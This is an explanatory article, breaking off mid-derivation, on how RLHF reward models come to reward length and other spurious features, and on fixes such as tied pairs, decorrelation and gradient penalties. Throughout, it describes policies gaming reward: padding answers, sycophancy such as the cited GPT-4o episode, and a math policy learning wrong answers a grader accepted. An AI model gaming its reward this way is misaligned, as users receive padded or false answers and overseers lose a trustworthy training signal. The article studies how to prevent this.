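# Using counterfactual and decorrelated data to correct what text reward models reward

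## What a text reward model scores, and how a policy exploits it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it where nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a different chatbot. A reader may well prefer one, but there is no answer key. So developers collect many such preferences, fit a second model to them, and use its output to train the language model.

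The second model, the reward model, takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. The language model in training is called the policy, the reinforcement-learning term for whatever picks the actions. Here the actions are tokens, the words and pieces of words that make up a text. Because the reward model only approximates human judgement, a policy can raise its score without writing better answers (reward hacking), for instance by writing more, adding bold type or agreeing with the user.

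### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss

The training data consist of preference pairs, each with two answers to one prompt and a label saying which is better. The labels can come from sources other than hired raters. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used three datasets. One had human labels on long answers to open questions, and another took its labels from upvotes on StackExchange, a question-and-answer site. In the third, a language model wrote both answers, under prompts that asked for better or worse ones. Some procedures also let raters declare a tie, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes.

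To get from pairs to scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952. It ties the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B to the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The difference inside the brackets is the margin. A margin of 0 means even odds, a margin of 1 means a 73% chance that the judge prefers A, and a margin of 2.4 means 92%. Training then adjusts the reward model until the recorded labels are as likely as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

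$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $y_c$ is the answer the judge chose and $y_r$ the one the judge rejected. A pair that the model ranks correctly by a margin of 2 costs 0.13. With no margin the cost is 0.69, and a pair ranked wrongly by 2 costs 2.13.

In the usual design, as Lambert describes it, developers take an existing language model and add a small linear layer that turns the model's internal state at the last token into a single score for the whole answer. Only differences between scores matter, because adding 5 to every score changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. Each label records which answer won but not why, so if the winner was both more accurate and longer, increasing the reward for either accuracy or length would lower the loss.

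### A reward model with two weights

A real reward model has millions or billions of parameters. A toy version with two is enough to show the problem, and it will serve as the running example:

$$r = 1.0 \times \text{quality} + 0.8 \times \text{length}$$

The units are arbitrary. Suppose a user asks why bread dough rises, and consider three answers.

| Version | Answer | Quality | Length | Score |
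|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yeast ferments sugars in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide, which the gluten traps as bubbles. | 2 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Padded | There are several things to consider when we ask why bread dough rises. Yeast ferments sugars in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide, which the gluten traps as bubbles. That, in short, is the reason why bread dough rises. | 2 | 4 | 5.2 |
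| Factually degraded | Yeast ferments sugars in the dough and gives off carbon monoxide, which the gluten traps as bubbles. | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |

Padding the original answer raises its score by 2.4, although it adds no information. The original scores only 1.0 more than the false answer. Padding the false answer in the same way brings its score to 4.2, which is 1.4 more than the correct short answer. This reward model would still look sound on pairs of similar length, because its weight on quality has the right sign and is larger than its weight on length.

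### How the policy uses the score

The most common way to train a policy on the score is the policy gradient. In its simple form, known as REINFORCE, it reads:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - b(x)\big) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

$J$ is the policy's average score, and $\theta$ denotes its parameters. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts $x$ and the answers $y$ that the policy writes. $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the policy gives to the $t$-th token, given the prompt and the tokens before it, and the gradient of its logarithm is the change in parameters that makes that token more likely. The advantage, $r(x,y) - b(x)$, is the score minus a baseline $b$. Subtracting the baseline makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its expected value. A common baseline is the average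 score of the policy's other answers to the same prompt.

The update makes every token of an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the policy writes the three answers about bread in the table and the padded false one. If the baseline for each answer is the average score of the other three, the padded correct answer has an advantage of +2.27, the padded false answer +0.93, the short correct original −0.93, and the short false answer −2.27. The update therefore makes the short correct answer less likely and the padded false one more likely. Because all tokens in an answer share one advantage, the update reinforces the word "monoxide" in the padded version as much as the padding around it. Some algorithms, such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), use an additional network to estimate a separate value for each token, but that network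 is also trained on scores of whole answers.

Developers normally subtract a penalty from the score, equal to $\lambda$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. The penalty limits that movement, but the score still rewards padding more than accuracy. The policy that maximises score minus penalty multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the answer's score, and rescales the results to sum to 1. With $\lambda = 1$, the odds of the padded answer against the original rise about elevenfold ($e^{2.4}$), while the odds of the original against the false one rise by a factor of 2.7.

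Best-of-N samples N answers, scores each and keeps the highest-scoring one, without training the policy. Of the four answers about bread, it returns the padded correct one, or the padded false one if the padded correct one is missing. Suppose the quality and length of answers to a prompt are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 unit and 3 units. Picking the best of 16 by quality alone would raise quality by 1.77 units on average. Picking by the toy reward still raises quality, but by only 0.68 units, and adds 4.9 units of length.

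Both methods treat the score as a number that arrives once an answer is complete. Neither asks for the derivative of the score with respect to the text, so what shapes the policy is how the score differs between answers it might actually write. The direction of the reward, in this sense, means which changes to an answer raise its score, and by how much relative to one another. (Where inputs are continuous, as with pixel values, one can compute a derivative and penalise it; tokens are discrete, which makes that remedy awkward.)

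### Why the ratio of the weights matters more than their size

Suppose the policy can gain either 3 units of length or 1 unit of quality from the same number of training steps, or from the same movement away from the starting model. This is plausible, since any language model can add an introductory sentence, whereas getting more facts right may require knowledge that the policy lacks. The extra length adds 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 to the reward and the extra quality adds 1.0, so optimisation moves the policy towards length.

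Shrinking the reward does not help. Halving both weights reduces the gains to 1.2 and 0.5, and dividing the weights by ten reduces the gains to 0.24 and 0.10. Best-of-N would still return the same answers, because the ranking has not changed. Under a KL penalty, halving both weights has the same effect as doubling $\lambda$, so the policy moves less but in the same direction.

Changing the ratio of the weights can change which behavior earns more reward. If only the length weight is cut, to 0.2, padding adds 0.6 to the score and quality adds 1.0, so the policy gains more by improving quality. The two gains are equal at a length weight of one third. That threshold depends on both the policy and the reward model, so a correction that is good enough for one policy may not be good enough for another. If another policy could produce 10 units of padding with the effort it needs for 1 unit of quality,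 a length weight of 0.2 would still give padding a gain of 2.0, against 1.0 for quality.

### Core and spurious features

A core feature is a property that makes an answer better, such as correctness or relevance. A spurious feature predicts the preference label in the training data but does not make the answer better. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) bases its analysis on this distinction, using "causal" for core. The paper studies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO uses the same loss as reward model training, but applies it to a score computed from the policy's own probabilities, so the distinction applies to both.

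They also note that a spurious feature can influence annotators. For example, some raters pick the longer of two equally good answers. Length is still spurious in this case because its correlation with the label should not determine what the policy does later. They formally assume that human preferences stay the same when the spurious features change and the causal ones are held fixed. This conflicts with their own length example if "preferences" means the raters' recorded choices. The assumption works better if it means the preferences people would stand by on reflection, but then someone has to decide what those are.

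Length is the best-known candidate, and Singhal and colleagues found early on that it could account for most of the reward a policy gained. Among other candidates, *BiasReducer* (2026) lists formatting (a preference driven by presentation, such as Markdown structure) and sycophancy (a preference for answers that agree with or defer to the user). *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) uses simple counts of characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) adds overconfidence, redundant whitespace and invented supporting details, and describes these biases as present in state-of-the-art reward models.

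These problems can also reach users. After an update in April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o told a user who claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet" that this was "incredibly powerful". Lambert uses the episode to illustrate how preference data that give too much weight to support and too little to accuracy can reinforce such behaviour.

A correlation between a feature and a reward model's scores does not by itself show that the model rewards that feature. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations between length and score of roughly 0.27 to 0.37 on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. A model that rewards padding could produce these correlations, but so could one that rewards thoroughness, if thorough answers tend to be longer. Distinguishing the two requires pairs of answers that differ in length but not thoroughness, or the reverse.

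### Counterfactual pairs, tied pairs and decorrelating data

A counterfactual pair is an answer and an edited version of it in which, as far as possible, only one feature has changed. The table above contains two such pairs. The original and padded answers differ in length but are equal in quality, while the original and degraded answers differ in correctness but are equal in length. An edit can change more than the intended feature. If the padding had opened with "Great question!", it would have added flattery as well as length, and either could have caused a higher score.

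A tied pair, or tie, is two answers labelled equally good. Training on one teaches the reward model to ignore whatever differs between the answers. The original and padded answers are a tie, so the margin between them should be 0, but the toy reward model gives 2.4. A human rater may also declare a tie because better facts in one answer balance clearer writing in the other. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, use a stricter definition, in which the two answers have identical core features and different spurious ones. They write the margin as a core part plus a spurious part, so on this kind of tie the core part is zero and any remaining margin measures reliance on spurious features. In practice, they make ties by editing the preferred answer, which preserves its core features only approximately.

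Ties alone are not enough, because a reward model that gave every answer the same score would satisfy all of them and be useless. Pairs of original and degraded answers rule out this solution, because their labels strictly prefer the original and length does not indicate which answer that is.

Decorrelation balances, reweights or extends the whole set of training pairs until the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. If the longer answer wins 70 pairs out of 100, dropping 40 of those 70 leaves 30 wins for longer answers and 30 for shorter ones. Singhal and colleagues balanced the pairs separately for each size of length difference. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) instead adds pairs whose labels and weights bring the average difference in style between winners and losers to zero. Unlike in a counterfactual pair, content and style may still change together within any single pair of a balanced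 dataset.

Length complicates this because it is often a good sign of quality. Singhal and colleagues allow that optimising for length may be legitimate, since a longer answer can be more informative. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) treats length as a confounder, a variable entangled with what people want, either through a shared cause or through biased data collection. One line is enough to give the boiling point of water, but instructions for replacing a car's brake pads need more, and a version that leaves out half the steps is worse as well as shorter. In the running example, the steps count as quality, and the 0.8 is the extra reward the model gives for words. So in a fair tied pair, one answer adds words but no content to the other, and even that pair is not a tie if the prompt asks for a 500-word essay.

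## Why penalising the input gradient is awkward for text

A reward model that over-rewards padding is too sensitive to it, so an obvious fix is to make the model less sensitive. With continuous inputs, such as the pixel values of an image, developers can do this by penalising the input gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as each input number changes. The penalty pushes the model towards an output that changes slowly around each training example. The gradient describes changes that can occur in an image, since a slightly brighter image is still an image, but it mostly doesn't describe changes that can occur in text.

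### A gradient penalty on token embeddings

Language models do convert text into continuous numbers. The first layer replaces each token with its embedding, a learned vector that often has a few thousand entries. If $e_1, \dots, e_T$ are the embeddings of an answer's $T$ tokens, the penalised loss for a preference pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pen}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big) + \lambda \sum_{y \in \{y_c,\, y_r\}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left\lVert \frac{\partial r(x,y)}{\partial e_t} \right\rVert^2$$

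where $\lambda$ now sets the strength of the penalty. Software can compute this, at some extra cost. The trouble lies in what the gradient describes.

Word embeddings are isolated points in a very large space, so a vector one hundredth of the way from "dioxide" to "monoxide" is not the embedding of any word. This problem arose in research on explaining language models' predictions. Integrated Gradients, a method for crediting a prediction to individual words, averages the gradient along a straight line from each word's embedding to that of a blank token. In *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, Sanyal and Ren (2021) objected that the points on this line do not represent text. On a set of movie-review sentences, they measured the average distance from such points to the nearest real word as 0.344 for one small language model and 0.669 for another. Bending the path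 towards real words cut these distances to 0.227 and 0.439, and the resulting explanations beat those of the straight-line method and other baselines in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024), a later variant, starts from the same observation. These experiments used sentiment classifiers, but a reward model is also trained only on the embeddings of real tokens, and its behaviour between them need not reflect how it scores text.

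The penalty above evaluates the gradient only at real tokens, which avoids those in-between points. But the gradient describes only tiny moves away from a token, and a writer or a policy can only add, delete or replace whole tokens. Suppose $s$ runs from 0 at "dioxide" to 1 at "monoxide", and the score along the way is $2.8 - (3s^2 - 2s^3)$. The slope is zero at both ends, so the penalty along this line is zero, yet the score falls by 1.0 from one word to the other. If the score is instead $2.8 + 0.1\sin(20\pi s)$, the slope at both ends is about 6.3, which would incur a heavy penalty, although the two words score the same. These functions are contrived, but a deep network could represent either.

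Length is even harder to handle with a gradient penalty, because answers of different lengths lie in different spaces. An answer with $T$ tokens and $d$ numbers per token is a point in a space of $T \times d$ dimensions. With one token per word and 4,096 numbers per token, the original answer about bread is a list of 69,632 numbers and the padded one is a list of 163,840. No series of small changes leads from one to the other, and length is not a coordinate, so one can't take a partial derivative with respect to it. Developers could give every answer the same number of slots and fill the unused ones with blanks, but adding a word would then mean replacing a blank, which is still a jump of a whole token. Models also normally mask out blanks, so the gradient at those slots is zero.

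### A smaller gradient can point the same way

Even if none of this mattered, and the toy reward took quality and length as two continuous inputs, the penalty could still favour the wrong reward model. The toy reward's gradient would be (1.0, 0.8), with a squared norm of 1.64. Halving both weights lowers the squared norm to 0.41, but a policy choosing between 3 units of length and 1 of quality still picks length (1.2 against 0.5). Cutting only the length weight, to 0.2, makes the policy pick quality but lowers the squared norm only to 1.04. The penalty is therefore smaller for the halved weights, although they don't change the policy's choice.

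This comparison leaves out the labels. A reward model has to fit them as well, so it cannot shrink its weights for free, and the compromise can change their ratio. Near the best fit, a quadratic function approximates the label loss. Let $w_i^0$ be the best-fitting weight on feature $i$, and let the curvature $h_i$ measure how quickly the loss rises as the weight moves away from that value. If the features vary independently across pairs, the penalised problem and its solution are

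$$\min_w \; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i h_i\,(w_i - w_i^0)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i w_i^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w_i = \frac{h_i}{h_i + \lambda}\, w_i^0$$

The penalty shrinks a weight less when the loss has higher curvature in that weight. In the Bradley-Terry loss, this curvature grows with the square of the typical difference in the corresponding feature between the two answers of a pair. In the best-of-N example, the spreads are 1 unit for quality and 3 for length, so the curvatures are in the ratio 1 to 9. If they are 1 and 9 and $\lambda = 1$, the quality weight falls from 1.0 to 0.5, but the length weight falls only from 0.8 to 0.72. The policy can now gain 2.16 through length and 0.5 through quality, which is a worse ratio than before the penalty.

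If the training answers differed a lot in quality and little in length, the curvatures would swap. The weights would become 0.9 and 0.4, and the gains 1.2 for length and 0.9 for quality, which is better but still not enough. So a gradient penalty can shift the ratio and may even help, but the direction of the shift depends on how much each feature varies in the data, not on which feature makes an answer good.

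### Comparing two real texts

The alternative is a finite difference, the change in score between two texts:

$$\Delta r = r(x, y') - r(x, y)$$

Here $y'$ is an edited version of $y$ in which, ideally, one feature has changed. In the running example, padding the original answer gives a difference of +2.4, and replacing "dioxide" with "monoxide" gives −1.0. A policy could write either $y$ or $y'$, and the two need not have the same number of tokens. The policy learns from this same difference.

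For two texts with equally many tokens, calculus connects this difference to the gradient. If $e$ and $e'$ are their embeddings, then

$$r(x,y') - r(x,y) = \int_0^1 \nabla r\big(e + s(e'-e)\big)\cdot(e'-e)\, ds$$

The finite difference between two texts is the sum of the small slopes along any path between them, so it does not matter that those slopes belong to points where there is no text. Explanation methods such as Sanyal and Ren's rely on the same fact when they require the words' credits to add up to the difference in output between the two ends of the path.

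One can also define smoothness on this basis. *KItCAT* (2026), which concerns training language models on small amounts of text, limits how far a model's predictions move, on average, when someone corrupts the input without changing the correct output. It contrasts this smoothness over a discrete space with the gradient-based kind. For a reward model, padding is such a change and should leave the score the same, while the factual error should clearly lower it. Pairs of texts let developers set a separate target for each kind of edit, whereas the gradient penalty has the same target, zero, in every direction.

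A finite difference covers only one edit to one answer, and someone has to write that edit, whereas a single backward pass gives the derivative with respect to every embedding in the answer. A reward model that has learned to ignore one introductory sentence may still reward another.

### Gradient supervision from counterfactual pairs

Before researchers took up this problem in reward models, *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision* (Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel, 2020) combined the two approaches by using pairs of real examples to set the direction of the input gradient. The models were classifiers, and the two examples in each counterfactual pair differed by a minimal edit that changed the label, such as rewriting a film review from positive to negative. The closest match in the running example is the original answer paired with its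 factually degraded version, not with its padded version.

Let $x_i$ and $x_j$ be the two members of a pair, as vectors, and let $g_i = \nabla_x f(x_i)$ be the gradient of the model's output at the first. The target direction is the vector from one to the other, $\hat g_i = x_j - x_i$. The extra loss is the cosine distance between the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{GS} = 1 - \frac{g_i \cdot \hat g_i}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert \hat g_i\rVert}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{main}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{GS}$$

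Cosine distance depends on the angle between two vectors, not their magnitudes. In the toy model, the vector from the degraded answer to the original is (1, 0), because only quality changes. The gradient (1.0, 0.8) has a cosine of 0.78 with it, which gives a loss of 0.22. Halving both weights leaves the loss at 0.22, while cutting the length weight to 0.2 reduces it to 0.02. The gradient's norm showed the reverse pattern, falling more when both weights were halved than when only the length weight was cut.

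Teney and colleagues justify the loss with a Taylor expansion. For two nearby points,

$$f(x_j) \approx f(x_i) + \nabla f(x_i)\cdot(x_j - x_i)$$

and the higher-order terms are small enough to drop. Since the labels differ, the output should change as much as possible between the points, and for a gradient of fixed length the change is largest when the gradient is parallel to $x_j - x_i$. The doubtful step is "nearby". They define the edits as minimal in meaning, but the expansion needs vectors that are close together. One changed word can turn a review from praise to scorn, and a deep encoder may well place the two versions far apart.

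Their own text models mostly avoid this problem, because the "input" in the equations is a feature vector, not a string of tokens. For sentiment, they averaged the 50-number embeddings of up to 32 tokens from a review and passed the average to a linear classifier. Replacing one token in 32 moves the average by only 1/32 of the distance between the two embeddings, and the average has 50 entries however long the sentence is. Because the classifier is linear, its output before the final squashing function has the same gradient everywhere, so the first-order expansion is exact. But averaging also discards length. A sentence written out twice has the same average as the sentence written once, so this representation could not have been used to correct a preference for longer text.

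The method requires two extra backward passes per batch because the loss contains a gradient, which training has to differentiate again. Teney and colleagues tested it on IMDb film reviews and copies that crowdworkers had edited to reverse the sentiment, with 3,414 reviews in the training set across both kinds. They also tested it on natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For this task, they trained on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs based on image captions, and used MultiNLI to test the model on more varied writing. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

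| Training | IMDb, original | IMDb, edited | SNLI, original | SNLI, edited | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original examples only | 82.6 | 55.3 | 42.0 | 59.0 | 46.0 |
| With edited examples added | 82.0 | 88.7 | 39.1 | 57.8 | 42.4 |
| With gradient supervision as well | 83.8 | 91.2 | 44.4 | 61.2 | 46.8 |
| Gradient supervision from random pairs | 49.2 | 52.0 | 40.4 | 58.6 | 45.7 |

Adding the edited reviews to the training data raised accuracy on edited reviews by 33.4 points, and gradient supervision added another 2.5. Gradient supervision also raised accuracy by 0.8 to 2.3 points on reviews and posts from Amazon, Twitter and Yelp. In language inference, training on the edited examples as ordinary data lowered accuracy, but gradient supervision more than made up the loss.

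Random pairs reduced the sentiment model to chance performance, so constraining the gradient in an arbitrary direction does not produce the benefit. The random pairs did much less damage in language inference, probably because the weight $\lambda$ was 0.01 there, compared with 20 for sentiment.

The results on images are similar but weaker. For questions about pictures, Teney and colleagues made counterfactuals by masking the regions that people had looked at when answering. Their test set breaks the usual link between a question's opening words and its answer. Adding gradient supervision to their stronger baseline, already trained with the masked images, raised accuracy from 46.0% to 46.8%. The whole gain came from yes/no questions (61.3% to 64.5%), whose scores they describe as extremely variable, while scores in the other two categories fell slightly. In object recognition, mean average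 precision rose from 64.0 to 65.2 on photographs from which an editing model had removed something.

Teney and colleagues left large language models to future work, and their method may be less useful in a reward model. A classifier trained on shuffled examples gets no information about which review is an edit of which. The Bradley-Terry loss already compares two answers, so it can use a counterfactual pair without a gradient term. The cosine loss also reaches zero only when the gradient lies entirely in the direction of the edit. Training on a pair that differs only in correctness would therefore make the model less sensitive to length, as intended, but also less sensitive to relevance, which it should still reward.

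### Smoothness methods for language models in 2026

Gradients and smoothness have returned in recent work on reward hacking, though usually not with respect to the input text. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, penalise the gradient of the policy's average score $J$ with respect to the policy's own parameters $\theta$:

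$$\max_\theta \; J(\theta) - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla_\theta J(\theta)\rVert^2$$

Parameters are continuous, so computing a penalty on their gradient raises none of the difficulties that tokens cause. Second derivatives can be avoided by computing the gradient, moving the parameters a small step along it and computing it again. The change in the gradient, divided by the step size, gives the correction.

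The penalty steers the policy away from sharp peaks, where a slight change in parameters would lose much of the score. Ackermann and colleagues argue that such peaks are often errors in the reward model, because true quality should not change abruptly between similar answers. Suppose the true reward differs by at most $L\delta$ between two answers within a distance $\delta$ of each other. Suppose also that in a share $P$ of the pairs the policy generates, the answers are that close but their scores differ by more than $K$, where $K > L\delta$. The reward model's Bradley-Terry loss then exceeds its minimum by at least $2\,(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta))^2\,P$. With $L\delta = 0.5$, $K = 2$ and $P = 10\%$, the excess is at least 0.013.

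The proof that flat regions of parameter space lead to fewer such pairs treats answers as points in a continuous space, which the policy draws from a normal distribution. Text does not fit this description, and the paper acknowledges that a distance between two answers is hard to define. The method therefore avoids the problem that made the input gradient awkward, but its justification still faces it.

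The method nevertheless worked well in experiments. On AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions for testing chatbots, a 3-billion-parameter policy trained with gradient regularisation beat reference answers 59.2% of the time, as judged by another language model, against 52.8% with a tuned KL penalty and 44.2% with neither. On school mathematics problems graded by a small language model, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained without any penalty learned to give wrong answers that the grader accepted, and got only 1.9% of test problems right. The KL penalty raised this to 55.5% and gradient regularisation to 67.8%. Resetting the KL penalty's reference model to the current policy every few hundred steps also led to flatter regions. In a summarisation task, this raised one small policy's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% but made no difference to another's, which was already 82.5%.

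Gradient regularisation can move a policy from easy ways of earning reward towards harder, more valuable ones. In a version of the mathematics task with fixed rules, the reward combined points for correctness and formatting. An unregularised 0.5-billion-parameter policy concentrated on formatting and reached 52.1% accuracy. With gradient regularisation, it reached 56.2% and earned slightly fewer points for formatting.

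However, it does this without changing the reward, so the padded answer about bread would score 5.2 before and after. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the method may favour "flat but incorrect maxima", although they did not observe any. A steady bonus for length could create one, because the score would rise evenly until answers reached the maximum length and then level off. Their preference-based experiments provide little evidence about this case, since they capped answers at 106 tokens.

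Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, perturb the reward model instead, specifically the weights of its final linear layer. For each answer they calculate how far these weights would have to move before the answer's advantage changed sign, and they give less influence to answers whose sign flips easily. If $A_j$ is the advantage of answer $j$, $h_j$ the vector that enters the final layer and $\bar h$ the average of these vectors over the policy's answers to the same prompt, then

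$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert}, \qquad \tilde A_j = \Big(1 - \frac{\epsilon}{\Delta_j}\Big) A_j$$

where $\epsilon$ sets how large an error in the weights to guard against.

In the toy model this helps. If the baseline is the average of all four answers about bread, the padded false answer has an advantage of +0.7 and the short correct one has −0.7, both with the wrong sign. The other two answers have advantages of +1.7 and −1.7. With $\epsilon = 0.3$, the wrong updates shrink to 0.23 in size and the other two to 1.23. Across all four answers, the push towards length falls by 40% and the push towards quality stays the same.

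The method dampens whichever feature currently decides the signs, so the improvement depends on length being the dominant feature. If the length weight were 0.2, quality would decide the signs, and the same formula would weaken the push towards quality and leave length alone. Ono and colleagues report that the method had better win rates than the alternatives in most of their settings, as judged by a separate reward model that stood in for human preferences.

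*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) comes closest to a smoothness penalty on the text itself. A reward model can score a text after every token, although developers normally use only the last score. The paper penalises the squared difference between the scores after adjacent tokens and adds a term that pulls each intermediate score towards the final one. Each difference is a finite difference between two real pieces of text, one a token longer than the other, so the method avoids the problems that embeddings and changing dimensions cause for an input gradient. The penalty applies equally to all tokens, whether or not they carry any substance.

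That uniformity favours padding, because a penalty on individual jumps does little to reduce a large total that builds up slowly. The padded answer is 23 words longer than the original. If its extra 2.4 points accumulate evenly, each word adds about 0.10, and the squared jumps sum to 0.25. A single drop of 1.0 at the word "monoxide" adds 1.0 to the penalty, four times as much.

In Nikulkov's version, the penalty also adjusts only the earlier score in each adjacent pair and treats the later one as a fixed target. It therefore affects the score of the complete answer, which is the one that trains the policy, only indirectly, through the parameters that all the scores share. For a reward model with 8 billion parameters, accuracy on complete answers stayed almost the same (92.6% before and 92.5% after), while accuracy halfway through an answer rose from 51.1% to 84.7%. When he used a very strong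 jump penalty alone, accuracy on complete answers dropped to 87.3%, an example of the trade-off with fit.

He aimed for interpretable scores and more efficient training, and reports gains on both. Using one frozen model both to score answers and to estimate the value of each token reduced peak memory by 27%. He tested the quality of the policies in a different set-up, where a small trainable add-on to the frozen model estimated the values. Quality did not change measurably there. A language-model judge preferred the new policy in 33.7% of comparisons and the baseline in 34.3%.

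## How preference data teaches a wrong direction, and how tied pairs correct it

Smoothness penalties leave the preference data unchanged. But the model learns its weight on length from the labels, so changing the data is a more direct repair. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya and colleagues work out which properties of a dataset produce such a weight and propose adding tied pairs to shrink it.

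They derive their results for DPO, where the margin of a pair is $\beta(\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}})\cdot\Delta\phi$. Here $\Delta\phi$ is the winner's features minus the loser's, $\theta$ and $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ are the policy's and the starting model's weights on those features, and $\beta$ is a constant that controls how far the policy may move. A linear reward model's score is a sum of features weighted by $w$, so its margin is $w \cdot \Delta\phi$. Both margins enter the same loss, $-\log\sigma(\text{margin})$, so replacing $\beta(\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}})$ with $w$ turns a result about DPO into one about the reward model. The examples below use the reward model, with $\beta = 1$.

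### How a weight on length arises

Let $q$ and $\ell$ be the differences in quality and length between the winner and the loser of a pair, so that the margin is $m = w_q q + w_\ell \ell$. For small margins, the loss is close to a quadratic:

$$-\log\sigma(m) \;\approx\; \log 2 - \frac{m}{2} + \frac{m^2}{8} \;=\; \frac{(m-2)^2}{8} + \text{constant}$$

Training therefore pulls the margin of every pair towards 2, whether the winner was much better or only slightly better. This is ordinary least-squares regression, and the best weight on length is

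$$w_\ell = \frac{2\,\big(\mathbb{E}[q^2]\,\mathbb{E}[\ell] - \mathbb{E}[q\ell]\,\mathbb{E}[q]\big)}{\mathbb{E}[q^2]\,\mathbb{E}[\ell^2] - \mathbb{E}[q\ell]^2}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the training pairs. Swapping $q$ and $\ell$ gives the weight on quality. Moya and colleagues derive the version for any number of features. Their approximation replaces the logistic function with a straight line, which is off by less than 0.02 for margins up to 1 and by less than 0.12 for margins up to 2, so the weights it gives are rough once margins grow.

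In the formula, length can acquire a weight in two ways. One is that winners are longer than losers on average, so $\mathbb{E}[\ell]$ is not zero. The longer answer wins 56% to 63% of the pairs in open preference datasets, a figure that *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) takes from Singhal and colleagues.

A small dataset shows how this could produce the toy reward model. In half of its pairs the answers are equally long and differ by 1 unit of quality, and raters pick the better one 75% of the time. In the other half the answers are equally good and differ by 1 unit of length, and raters pick the longer one 70% of the time. Then $\mathbb{E}[q] = 0.25$, $\mathbb{E}[\ell] = 0.2$, both mean squares are 0.5, and $\mathbb{E}[q\ell] = 0$. The formula gives a quality weight of 1.0 and a length weight of 0.8, exactly those of the toy model. (Without the approximation they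 would be 1.10 and 0.85.)

A spurious feature can get a large weight even if it is rare. Suppose exactly one answer in every pair uses bold type, and that answer wins 90% of the time. If bold type is unrelated to quality, its weight is $2 \times 0.8 / 1 = 1.6$. If only one pair in a hundred differs in bold type, the weight is $2 \times 0.008 / 0.01$, which is still 1.6. The weight of a rare feature grows more slowly during training, but towards the same value. Consistent with this, *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found in an experiment that biased examples making up less than 1% of the training data could give a reward model a significant format bias. A dataset can therefore teach the bias even when its overall statistics barely show it.

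### Correlation with quality

The other way depends on $\mathbb{E}[q\ell]$, which is not zero when length and quality differences go together. Moya and colleagues call this leakage, because weight meant for a core feature ends up on a spurious one. In the formula, $\mathbb{E}[q^2]\,\mathbb{E}[\ell]$ measures how well length predicts the winner. Leakage enters through the subtracted term, $\mathbb{E}[q\ell]\,\mathbb{E}[q]$, which removes the part of that prediction that quality already explains.

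The two terms cancel when raters choose by quality alone and the average length difference between two answers is proportional to their quality difference. Length then gets no weight, however strongly it correlates with quality. Moya and colleagues prove that the weight on spurious features is "generically" nonzero, meaning that it vanishes only for exceptional combinations of averages, but careful raters and a simple relation between length and quality are enough to produce one. So in this linear setting, correlation leads to a wrong direction only when something else also goes wrong.

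One likely cause is that a reward model can't measure quality perfectly. Suppose the true quality difference between two answers has a variance of 1, and the model's estimate of it contains an independent error with a variance of 1. Suppose also that the length difference equals the true quality difference plus independent variation with a variance of 1. Raters judge true quality and ignore length. The estimate and the length difference then predict the winner equally well, so the best linear reward model gives them equal weight. Length helps the prediction because it carries information about quality that the model's estimate misses. Rechecking the labels wouldn't change this, because they already reflect true quality.

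### Why balancing the average is not enough

Balancing the pairs for length makes $\mathbb{E}[\ell]$ zero. That fixes the dataset with the 75% and 70% majorities, where length and quality were uncorrelated. If a correlation remains, the length weight becomes

$$w_\ell = \frac{-2\,\mathbb{E}[q\ell]\,\mathbb{E}[q]}{\mathbb{E}[q^2]\,\mathbb{E}[\ell^2] - \mathbb{E}[q\ell]^2}$$

which is negative when the correlation is positive.

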